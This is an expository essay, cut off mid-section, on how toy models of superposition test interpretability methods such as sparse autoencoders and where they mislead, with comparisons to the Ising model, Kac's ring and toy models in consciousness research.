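# Toy models of superposition as tests of interpretability methods, and where they mislead about trained networks

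## Why interpretability needs systems with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the outputs of neural networks, mainly large language models, by their internal computations. The companies that build these models choose the data and the training procedure, but training determines what the network computes, and nobody has a full description of the result. A good part of the field's evidence therefore comes from toy models, which are simplified systems that isolate one mechanism and are small enough for a person to understand completely. Researchers also use them as testbeds, where the right answer is known and they can check whether an analysis method finds it. The best-known toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data and showed that they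 can store more separate properties of their input than they have dimensions.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit that computes one such sum is called a neuron, and its output is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are good, without anyone assigning a job to any particular neuron.

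The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, or a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a list of m fixed weights, one for each neuron. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by its weight and add the products. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while the direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation. Each neuron's own axis is one of infinitely many directions in the space.

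In some parts of a network, the neuron axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the axes change but the model computes the same thing. A ReLU that acts on each number separately removes this freedom, which makes the axes a privileged basis. It then makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

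### What a feature is

Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves or to dog heads, and directions in word embeddings for male versus female and singular versus plural. They call such things features. The term most commonly means a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space.

That is a working definition of a feature, and researchers know it is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, though they were not overly attached to it. Under that definition, a feature is roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a wider definition that includes any geometric structure in activation space, curved or straight, that predicts a concept and has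 a causal role in the behaviour tied to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word for neurons, directions and circuit components, among other things, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Some of the trouble comes from ambiguity in the word "feature". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that it sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to something outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The distinction matters for testing because a method can find a real direction but misidentify its content.

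Treating features as directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is its strength on the current input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the length of a concept's vector is its intensity. The standard illustration is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear, but the features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text or image.

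There is good evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent some concepts as directions in their activations. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes behaviour in the expected way. The strong form extends the claim to all concepts, and it has counterexamples. For instance, language models appear to place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, though Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers still dispute how to interpret that circle. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

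### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in large language models. Researchers therefore can't interpret these models just by cataloguing what each neuron represents, as they could if every feature had its own neuron.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and a direction's largest overlap with any other was on average only about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1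 means the same line. These overlaps cause interference, so when one feature is active, the readings for features with overlapping directions also change.

A worked example from Shi and colleagues represents three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, drawn from one point and spaced 120 degrees apart. A plane has only two dimensions, so the three arrows can't all be perpendicular, and each pair has a dot product of −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. The features are read back by measuring the activation along each arrow and applying a ReLU.

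| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Readings along the three arrows | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active at equal strength, the readout identifies the right pair but halves both values. If the second feature had strength 0.4 instead of 1, its reading would be −0.1, which the ReLU would set to zero. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no readout could distinguish the two.

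The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. If the three features switch on independently and each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. That falls to about 3 inputs in 10,000 when each is active one time in a hundred.

Superposition in trained language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with it but do not establish it, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest, in which two features that each align with one neuron are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

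### Two families of method

Feature extraction tries to recover the list of features from activations alone. Older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis return at most m directions for an m-dimensional space, which is too few if superposition holds. The usual tool is now the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with a wide middle layer, which researchers train to rebuild the activations of the network under study. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, lightly adapted, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

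z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, the b terms are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The decoder adds up one direction per latent, scaled by that latent's value, to give the reconstruction ĥ. These directions are the SAE's candidates for the feature directions. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second pushes most latents to zero on any given input, in the hope that each of the few nonzero latents will match one feature.

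That second term is an L1 sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents weighted by λ. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents (L0), but small changes to the weights usually leave that count unchanged, so it gives gradient-based training almost no signal. L1 encourages smaller values as well as fewer active latents, so an SAE tends to understate how strongly a feature is present. TopK sparsity replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, k, chosen in advance. The encoder keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

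A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may not match a feature of the network. The experimenter also chooses the number of latents. Shi and colleagues report SAEs with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. They also report a caution from the team that released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that an SAE with 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

Circuit analysis is the study of how the parts of a network combine to produce an output. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that still performs a given task. Others trace how features affect one another on a single prompt.

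The basic experiment in both is an intervention. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copying some of its activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the copied activations carry information about which country the prompt names. The experiment can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

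### The validation problem

An SAE trained on any activations always yields latents, and a search for circuits always yields a circuit. Scoring these results requires ground truth, meaning the features or mechanism that the experimenter either put there or has fully worked out. Nobody has the ground truth for a language model, so researchers rely on proxies instead, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. For one proxy, a language model describes a latent, and a second model uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. Chanin's audit found some of the standard proxies too unreliable to use.

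Judging an interpretability method by how plausible its results look is a poor substitute for scoring them against known answers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction and looked for a common theme. They found coherent themes for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Sharkey and colleagues add that human annotators in the same experiment gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Running a method again does not show which features are correct either. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, and without a list of the true features, we cannot tell which SAE came closer.

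What counts as a right answer also depends on the claim. Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

- the activations carry some information about a feature;
- a given kind of readout recovers its value accurately;
- the method has found the feature's actual direction;
- a reconstruction can stand in for the original activations without changing the network's behaviour;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed;
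- the explanation predicts what the network does in cases to which nobody fitted it.

The last is mechanistic faithfulness, and evidence for one of the others is not evidence for it. A replacement can give the same outputs as the original but compute them differently.

Toy models let researchers check an interpretability method's output against a known answer. For example, researchers can generate activations from chosen directions and compare those directions with the ones a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns. They can also write a network's weights by hand to carry out a known algorithm, then check whether a circuit-finding tool picks out the right parts.

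A method's score on a toy model measures its performance only on that model. Elhage and colleagues had to invent their data because no ground truth exists for real features, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a more limited claim for their synthetic data, which they call a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear and sparse, and the synthetic features are built that way, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a good reason to take failures more seriously than successes, but only if the synthetic data is no harder than real data. It can easily be harder in some respect, for example by having more features, or features with larger overlaps, than trained networks do. A success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in a language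 model.

A trained network may also have no single correct list of features. When researchers enlarge an SAE, they often see one latent split into several narrower ones, and they tend to treat this as a defect because they assume that one of the two versions must be wrong. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists describe an animal as organs, cells or molecules without supposing that only one description is true, and a trained network may likewise allow several decompositions that serve different purposes. Splitting is an error that lowers a method's score in a toy model with a fixed list of features, but it may not be an error in a language model.

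## How physics and consciousness research use simplified models, and how such models fail

Physicists and philosophers were arguing about what simplified models show long before large language models existed. Consciousness researchers face a harder version of the problem because they have no agreed way to tell whether a system very unlike a healthy adult human is conscious. In both fields, studying a very simple system has sometimes led to a correct conclusion about a complicated one and sometimes misled careful people.

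### Models with a theory behind them and models without one

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides toy models by whether they belong to a well-confirmed theory. An embedded toy model applies such a theory to a simplified case. The paper's example is a solar system with only the Sun and one planet. This model is strictly false because it leaves out the other planets and the moons. But Newton's laws cover those bodies too, so a physicist can add them, compute a better orbit and see how far off the simple answer was. An autonomous toy model doesn't belong to such a theory, so there is no general way to work out how much its omissions affect the result.

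The usual example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few steps the grid separates into blocks of one colour, even if every agent would have preferred a mixed city. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that this gives "how-possibly" understanding, because it shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes. But the model doesn't establish whether segregation arose that way in Chicago, where income, education and many other factors may have mattered.

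An embedded model can give "how-actually" understanding if its theory justifies the simplifications. The model may be approximately true and open to correction, like the one-planet orbit. The factors it omits may make no difference to the result. Or it may correctly describe how the system would behave if nothing disturbed it, with further laws covering the disturbances. Each of these justifications requires knowledge about the target that nobody has for Schelling's model. Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that some autonomous models fail to give how-actually understanding, and they allow that others may succeed.

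Autonomous models are also useful as first drafts. In one model from econophysics, randomly chosen pairs of agents pool all their money and divide it at random, and the resulting distribution has the general shape of incomes in many real economies. A later version lets agents save part of their money and fits the data better. But added realism can make a model harder to understand. A model of youth unemployment in Stockholm has 87,924 agents with states taken from demographic records, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that a researcher can grasp it as a whole.

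On this division, the 2022 toy model of superposition is autonomous. The mathematics of a small network may be exact, but no confirmed theory of trained networks predicts how the result changes with natural text or dozens of layers. Unlike Schelling's grid, which is not a city, the toy model is itself a neural network, which makes it more like a laboratory animal. The essay *the pea the mouse and the llm*, a defence of toy problems in machine learning, draws this comparison explicitly, but concedes that many treatments that succeed in mice fail in people.

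### The Ising model

Physics has a model that both misled its first user and went on to make some remarkably good predictions. According to *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), Wilhelm Lenz conceived it in 1920 and proposed it to his student Ernst Ising as a model of ferromagnetism, the property that lets iron stay magnetised without an external field. Each point of a lattice carries a spin, s, which is either +1 or −1. With no external field, the energy is

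E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive constant. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so each disagreement costs 2J. Heat works against this by randomising the spins. The question is whether a very large lattice has a temperature below which most spins point the same way.

Ising was assigned to study a three-dimensional solid, as *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) recounts, but he studied only a line of spins. A line is tractable because you can build it by repeatedly adding a spin whose state depends only on the spin before it. He solved this case exactly and found that the magnetisation falls to zero when the external field does.

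There is a quick way to see why. One disagreement is enough to split a chain into two halves that point in opposite directions, and it costs 2J however long the chain is. In a chain of N spins it can sit in any of N − 1 places. The free energy, which weighs the energy cost against the number of available arrangements, changes by

ΔF = 2J − kT ln(N − 1)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At any temperature above zero, this is negative for a long enough chain. Disagreements therefore appear spontaneously and destroy the order.

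Ising wrongly argued that the three-dimensional model would not be ferromagnetic either. In two dimensions, a patch of reversed spins has a closed boundary, and a boundary of length L adds 2JL to the energy. The boundary can continue in at most three directions at each step, so it has at most about 3ᴸ possible shapes, and the change in free energy is at least roughly L(2J − kT ln 3). When kT is below about 1.8J, this grows with L, so large reversed patches are rare and the model stays ordered. Rudolf Peierls used an argument of this kind to prove that the two-dimensional model is ordered at low temperatures, and the conclusion also holds in three dimensions.

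Ising solved the one-dimensional chain correctly, but he wrongly extended the result to three dimensions, which he had not solved. The physicist Karl Herzfeld noted in the same year, 1925, that the three-dimensional result still needed a proof. The model had a good theory behind it, but that did not help because nobody could do the calculation. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) is sympathetic to him on this point, since the two-dimensional solution was complete only in 1952 and no exact solution in three dimensions was known seventy years later.

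### Why the model still predicts real measurements

The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about a real material, including its chemistry and the motion of its atoms. Yet it gives accurate values for certain numbers that experimenters measure. As a material warms towards its critical temperature, T_c, the magnetisation M falls to zero according to a power law:

M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

Other quantities also follow power laws. The distance over which spins are correlated grows as |T − T_c|^−ν, and the response to a weak external field grows as |T − T_c|^−γ. The numbers β, ν and γ are called critical exponents.

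| Version of the model | β | ν | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field approximation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two dimensions | 1/8 | 1 | 7/4 |
| Three dimensions | about 0.326 | about 0.630 | about 1.237 |

The mean-field approximation replaces a spin's neighbours with their average. It is correct in high enough dimensions, but *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* notes that it is misleading for the chain. The two-dimensional values are exact and come from work that Lars Onsager began and C. N. Yang extended in 1952. The three-dimensional values are numerical estimates, which Pelissetto and Vicari collect with experimental results in their review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (2002). Measurements on liquid mixtures, some magnets and fluids at their critical points are close to the three-dimensional values.

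A fluid and a magnet have little in common at the scale of atoms, but near the critical temperature their correlated regions are far larger than the spacing between atoms. The renormalisation group, a theory developed mainly in the 1970s, describes what happens when we average spins over small blocks, rewrite the model in terms of the blocks, and repeat. Most details of the interaction matter less with each repetition. For short-range interactions, the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state still matter, and systems that share both have the same critical exponents, a property physicists call universality.

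Universality covers the exponents but not the critical temperature, which depends on the material. It also doesn't give every magnet the same exponents. The atomic magnets in iron can point in any direction, not just up or down, so iron belongs with a different model, for which β is about 0.37. The Ising model therefore describes a fluid near its liquid-gas critical point better than it describes iron.

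Physicists can trust the critical exponents of a simplified model because the renormalisation group independently explains why the missing details don't affect them. Interpretability researchers have no counterpart to it. Nobody has shown that toy-model results don't depend on depth, natural data or the choice of training procedure, in the way that the exponent β doesn't depend on a material's chemistry, so researchers have to check such factors one at a time.

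### The Kac ring and models without a target

Luczak (2017) argues in *Talk about toy models* that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything. The main example is a ring that the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in 1959 to clarify a puzzle about gases. The laws that govern molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet two gases that have mixed don't separate again. In 1872, Ludwig Boltzmann gave an explanation that assumed the velocities of molecules about to collide are uncorrelated. Critics objected that if you reversed every velocity, the gas would go back through its earlier states. They also pointed out that a closed mechanical system eventually returns close to its starting state, so it can't move towards equilibrium for ever.

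Kac's ring has N sites, each holding a white or a black ball. At each step every ball moves to the next site. Some of the sites, A in number, are active, and a ball that leaves an active site changes colour. Write δ for the number of white balls minus the number of black ones, divided by N. If colour is uncorrelated with sitting on an active site, a fraction μ = A/N of each colour changes at each step, which gives

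δ(t + 1) = (1 − 2μ) δ(t), and therefore δ(t) = (1 − 2μ)ᵗ δ(0).

According to the formula, the ring fades steadily to an even mixture, the analogue of a gas reaching equilibrium. For a ring of 25 sites, 9 of them active, that starts all white, the formula gives δ = 0.28 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.02 after three. But after 25 steps every ball has left every active site once and changed colour nine times, so the ring is entirely black and δ is −1, while the formula gives practically zero. After 50 steps every ball is white again.

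So the formula can't be right for all times, but it is right on average over the possible arrangements of active sites. If N is huge and t is much smaller than N, almost every individual ring also stays close to it. Kac had in mind values like 10²³ sites and a million steps. Rules that are reversible and eventually restore the starting state can therefore still produce steady fading for as long as anyone could watch.

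The Kac ring can show that two things are compatible even though no gas contains balls that change colour, because one example is enough. Luczak and Zuchowski (2020) make the same case for the Ehrenfests' toy models of irreversibility. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, disagrees about representation, arguing that a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it, and that a properly interpreted toy model gives up precision for generality. The ring could then represent what many irreversible systems share, such as a large-scale state that many small-scale arrangements can produce.

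The disagreement is partly about the word "represent", but Luczak's point is directly useful for testing interpretability methods. Suppose someone claims that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features whenever features are sparse. One artificial dataset on which it fails refutes that claim, even if the data look nothing like a language model's activations. But the same dataset is little help in estimating how often the method succeeds on real data.

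### Minimal networks in consciousness research

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal structure, and in particular with how far that structure resists division into independent parts. Global workspace theory instead explains consciousness by function, and holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) reviews toy models of both theories. Albantakis has helped to develop IIT and favours it in the review.

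A typical IIT toy model has 3 to 6 binary units with simple update rules, such as switching on only when two inputs are both on. The models are small largely because a full calculation has to consider every state, every subsystem and every way of partitioning it, and these multiply exponentially. Six binary units have 64 states, while a hundred have about 10³⁰. Small models let researchers work out what IIT implies. One surprising result is that neurons which are silent but have working connections may contribute to experience, a prediction that researchers are now evaluating.

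Albantakis cites a proposed network in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace. The network meets the functional criteria of global workspace theory, but the theory's supporters generally don't want to call it conscious. She argues that they must either accept it as minimally conscious or say what is missing, and that adding a minimum size merely to avoid the conclusion would be arbitrary. The example shows that nobody has stated sufficient conditions for a conscious workspace, though it doesn't refute the theory. Interpretability researchers could test their looser definitions of "feature" or "circuit" the same way, by building the smallest thing that meets the definition and asking whether anyone would accept it as a feature or circuit.

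IIT faced a similar challenge from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. IIT assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), for its integrated information. In the version that Aaronson (2014), in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, used, we split the system's variables into two groups, A and B. The quantity EI(A→B) is the entropy, or variety, of B's outputs when A's inputs are random and B's inputs are fixed. The two directions are then added:

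Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The Φ of the whole system is the value of Φ(A,B) for the split where Φ(A,B) is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group. A system that can be split into two nearly independent groups therefore has a low Φ.

Aaronson looked for a simple system with a high one. His takes n inputs as the coefficients of a polynomial and outputs the polynomial's values at n points, using arithmetic modulo a large prime p. Every group of outputs then depends on every group of inputs as strongly as possible. In fact all the splits tie for weakest, so the definition doesn't settle on a value. He broke the tie by keeping half the outputs and repeating each of them, which gives

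Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

or half of all the information the system holds. With n around 10¹⁴, this exceeds any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system does nothing but evaluate a polynomial, an operation that CDs and DVDs use for error correction. Aaronson concluded that a large Φ may be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient. He also noticed that his tie-breaking step had reduced the amount of integration, intuitively speaking, in order to secure a large Φ, which suggests that the definition is fragile.

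Tononi accepted the result and went further. In a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he held that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates is conscious. He argued that a theory should be tested against established facts, not intuition. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, but removing it hardly affects consciousness, and IIT can explain this by the cerebellum's lack of lateral connections between modules. Aaronson answered that a new thermometer must show boiling water as hotter than ice before anyone trusts it on harder cases. He added that Tononi could hardly treat the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as an established fact while refusing to do the same for a grid of gates.

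I find that last point hard to answer, but the exchange didn't settle the matter, and the reason is instructive.

The structure of Aaronson's system is fully known, but there is no agreed answer to how conscious it is, so Tononi could accept the score. Someone who tests a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data knows the true features and can compare them with the ones the autoencoder learned.

### Equal behaviour, different structure

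A memory unit that starts at 0 and flips whenever a 1 arrives will end up holding 1 if the sequence contained an odd number of ones. A row of gates, one for each bit, can compute the same thing by passing a running result from each gate to the next. The two give identical answers for any sequence no longer than the row, even though only the memory unit has feedback.

In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against integrated information theory (IIT) and other theories that identify consciousness with causal structure. A network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without feedback that behaves identically. According to IIT, a system without feedback is never conscious, so at most one of the two networks has experiences. Yet both would respond alike in every experiment, including when asked about their experiences. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such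 theories are either false or outside science.

Albantakis accepts the construction. IIT's own toy models include pairs of systems that pass through the same sequence of overall states but differ in causal structure and in Φ. She objects that healthy adults have first-person experience to back up their reports, and that the unfolded substitute would not. Another objection is that the argument works only if measurements of brain activity can't count as tests of a theory. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if IIT were true, we could no longer trust reports of experience, from which IIT takes its axioms.

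Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this problem because they can examine the inside of both networks. Flipping either the memory unit halfway through a sequence or the running result in the row of gates changes the final answer. But only the memory unit is reused at every step, and disabling it affects every bit at once. Input–output tests don't detect this difference, so mechanistic faithfulness needs separate evidence.

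The way in which a model is simple also matters. Wiese, in *Minimal models of consciousness*, distinguishes coarse-grained models, which describe only high-level properties, from models that deliberately distort and models that include only a few factors. One distorted measure is the perturbational complexity index, a practical proxy for integrated information, which nobody can compute for a whole brain. The index can distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia, so it is useful even to people who reject integrated information theory. The L1 penalty of a sparse autoencoder is a similar proxy for the number of active latents. Wiese argues that minimal models of consciousness may identify the properties that matter, but that for now we need detailed models of the mechanism to justify the choice of properties.

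### Five ways a simplification can fail

A simplified model can fail because it lacks the phenomenon it is meant to explain. Ising's one-dimensional chain does not spontaneously magnetise at any temperature above absolute zero, so it cannot explain why real magnets do. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the phenomenon in the model before trying to explain it, and by restoring some of what the model leaves out, such as a second dimension in Ising's case. Similarly, anyone using a small network to study how networks share neurons among several functions should first confirm that the small network does so.

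**The conclusion depends on an assumption that is false of the target.** The formula for the Kac ring requires colour to be uncorrelated with the active sites. If every second site is active, an all-white ring turns black after two steps and white after four, and it never settles. To detect this kind of failure, we can relax the assumption in the toy model, check whether the result still holds, and then measure whether the assumption is true of the target. For example, if the toy model's synthetic features switch on independently, we can generate some that tend to occur together.

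A toy model is a weak test of an interpretability method when both rest on the same assumption. For example, a sparse autoencoder's success on sparse, linear features is little evidence that it will work on other kinds of data. A test that could expose the method's failures needs data built on a different assumption, such as features that lie on a circle or are active most of the time. IIT's toy networks have a similar limit. Computing Φ for six units can expose an inconsistency in the theory, but it can't show that Φ measures consciousness.

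**The result is an artefact of the setup or training.** In an Ising chain of 100 spins at kT = J/4, each neighbouring pair disagrees with probability 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.0003. All the spins therefore agree 97% of the time, and a simulation would show what looks like a magnet. A chain of a million spins at the same temperature would contain over 300 disagreements. Changing the size exposes this artefact. For neural networks, we also need to vary the random starting weights, the optimiser and the length of training.

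**The target uses another mechanism.** A toy can show the right phenomenon, on reasonable assumptions and under every variation of the setup, and the target may still produce it some other way. For example, Schelling's rule and outright discrimination can both lead to segregated neighbourhoods. Further work on the toy can't show which mechanism is operating in the target. That requires an intervention or observation in the target for which the two mechanisms predict different results.

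### The dispute over research strategy

Researchers disagree about how much time to spend on toy models, since some failures show up only in the system being modeled. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, has complained in an interview about detailed research proposals that use toy models but include no step to check whether the same thing happens in real language models. He calls this a crucial mistake and thinks people who come to AI safety through theoretical arguments are especially prone to it.

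The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an opinion piece for neuroscientists, argues in favour of toy models. Networks with one to four neurons can solve many of the simple decision tasks that neuroscientists give to animals and people. Researchers have nevertheless modelled human behaviour on such tasks with Centaur, a language model of more than 70 billion parameters. Its mechanism is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a tool applied to it gives real insight. If a tool fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would go away in a larger model.

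The essay's best example concerns lesions, in which an experimenter silences part of a network to find out what it does. Researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives an inaccurate picture. This can happen when two connections carry the same signal and either is enough, because removing just one has no effect and both look useless. The researchers developed a method that silences combinations, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. Nanda has little reason to object to that sequence, since it ends with the check he wants, on a large model. His disagreement with the essay is about phenomena that appear only at scale, which The Transmitter concedes the smallest models can't reproduce.

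Checking a result in a larger model also requires deciding what would count as finding the same thing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models may correspond:

- they perform the same function;
- they emerge at a similar point in training;
- they occupy similar positions in the network;
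- they interact with other components in similar ways;
- they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested this on attention heads, the components a language model uses to draw on earlier words, and specifically on heads that attend to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The experiment used four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. Such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and in larger models they emerged earlier and became more selective. One curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's behaviour over training, but the heads' positions varied considerably more.

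These models share an architecture and training data, so this is an easy case for generalisation. Trott also measured where the heads attend, which is not enough to establish what they do. Even in this easy case, a claim that held for timing held much less well for position. A claim that a toy result "generalises" to language models is incomplete unless it specifies in which of these respects.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *SIDEs* (2024) that falsehood alone is no reason to reject an explanation of an AI system, since the natural sciences routinely use deliberate distortions. Her test is whether the distortion is part of a successful idealisation or merely deceives, and she finds that some leading explanation methods fail it. Physicists can explain why a model that leaves out a magnet's chemistry still gives the right critical exponents. A researcher who leaves out most of a language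 model should likewise explain why the omission does no harm, or at least measure its effect.

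## The 2022 toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that leaves out nearly everything about a language model except that it has fewer dimensions than features. It compresses a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original. Each of the n numbers is a feature, so the weights show which features the model kept and which direction represents each one.

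### The network and its data

Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Its density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that it is active. Features are active independently of one another, and in most of the experiments they all have the same density. The setup is based on three assumptions about natural data: most features are absent from most inputs, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

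The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that stores feature i in the m-dimensional activation h. The same direction reads the feature back, because Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every W_i. The network then adds a bias b_i to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i:

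L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the sum runs over all features and all inputs.

In one demonstration, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions keeps only the m most important features, however sparse they are.

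### Why the ReLU makes the difference

Without the ReLU, the output is WᵀWx + b. To reproduce every input, WᵀW would have to be the n × n identity matrix, which is impossible because its rank is at most m. Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier work on linear networks to show what training does instead. Up to constants, the loss is

L ~ Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. They call the first term feature benefit. It falls to zero as each feature's direction reaches length 1. The second term is interference, and any overlap between two directions increases it.

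Take two equally important features and one dimension, and write u and v for the squared lengths of their directions. The loss is then

(1 − u)² + (1 − v)² + 2uv = 1 + (1 − u − v)²

This loss is never below 1, which is the loss from storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other, so splitting the dimension between them can at best match it. If one feature is more important, storing only that feature gives the lowest loss.

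The ReLU changes the interference term. Elhage and colleagues group the loss by how many features are active at once:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + pⁿ L_n

When features are very sparse, the first two terms dominate. L₀ is the error on an empty input and only penalises positive biases. L₁ is the error on inputs with one active feature. If that feature has value 1, L₁ becomes

Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

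In the linear network, an overlap of −1 increased the loss as much as an overlap of +1. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero. A slightly negative bias can remove the error from small positive overlaps too, but it shrinks the outputs for active features.

### Two features in one dimension

We can work out exactly when sharing a dimension pays. Give both features an importance of 1, and compare two sets of weights.

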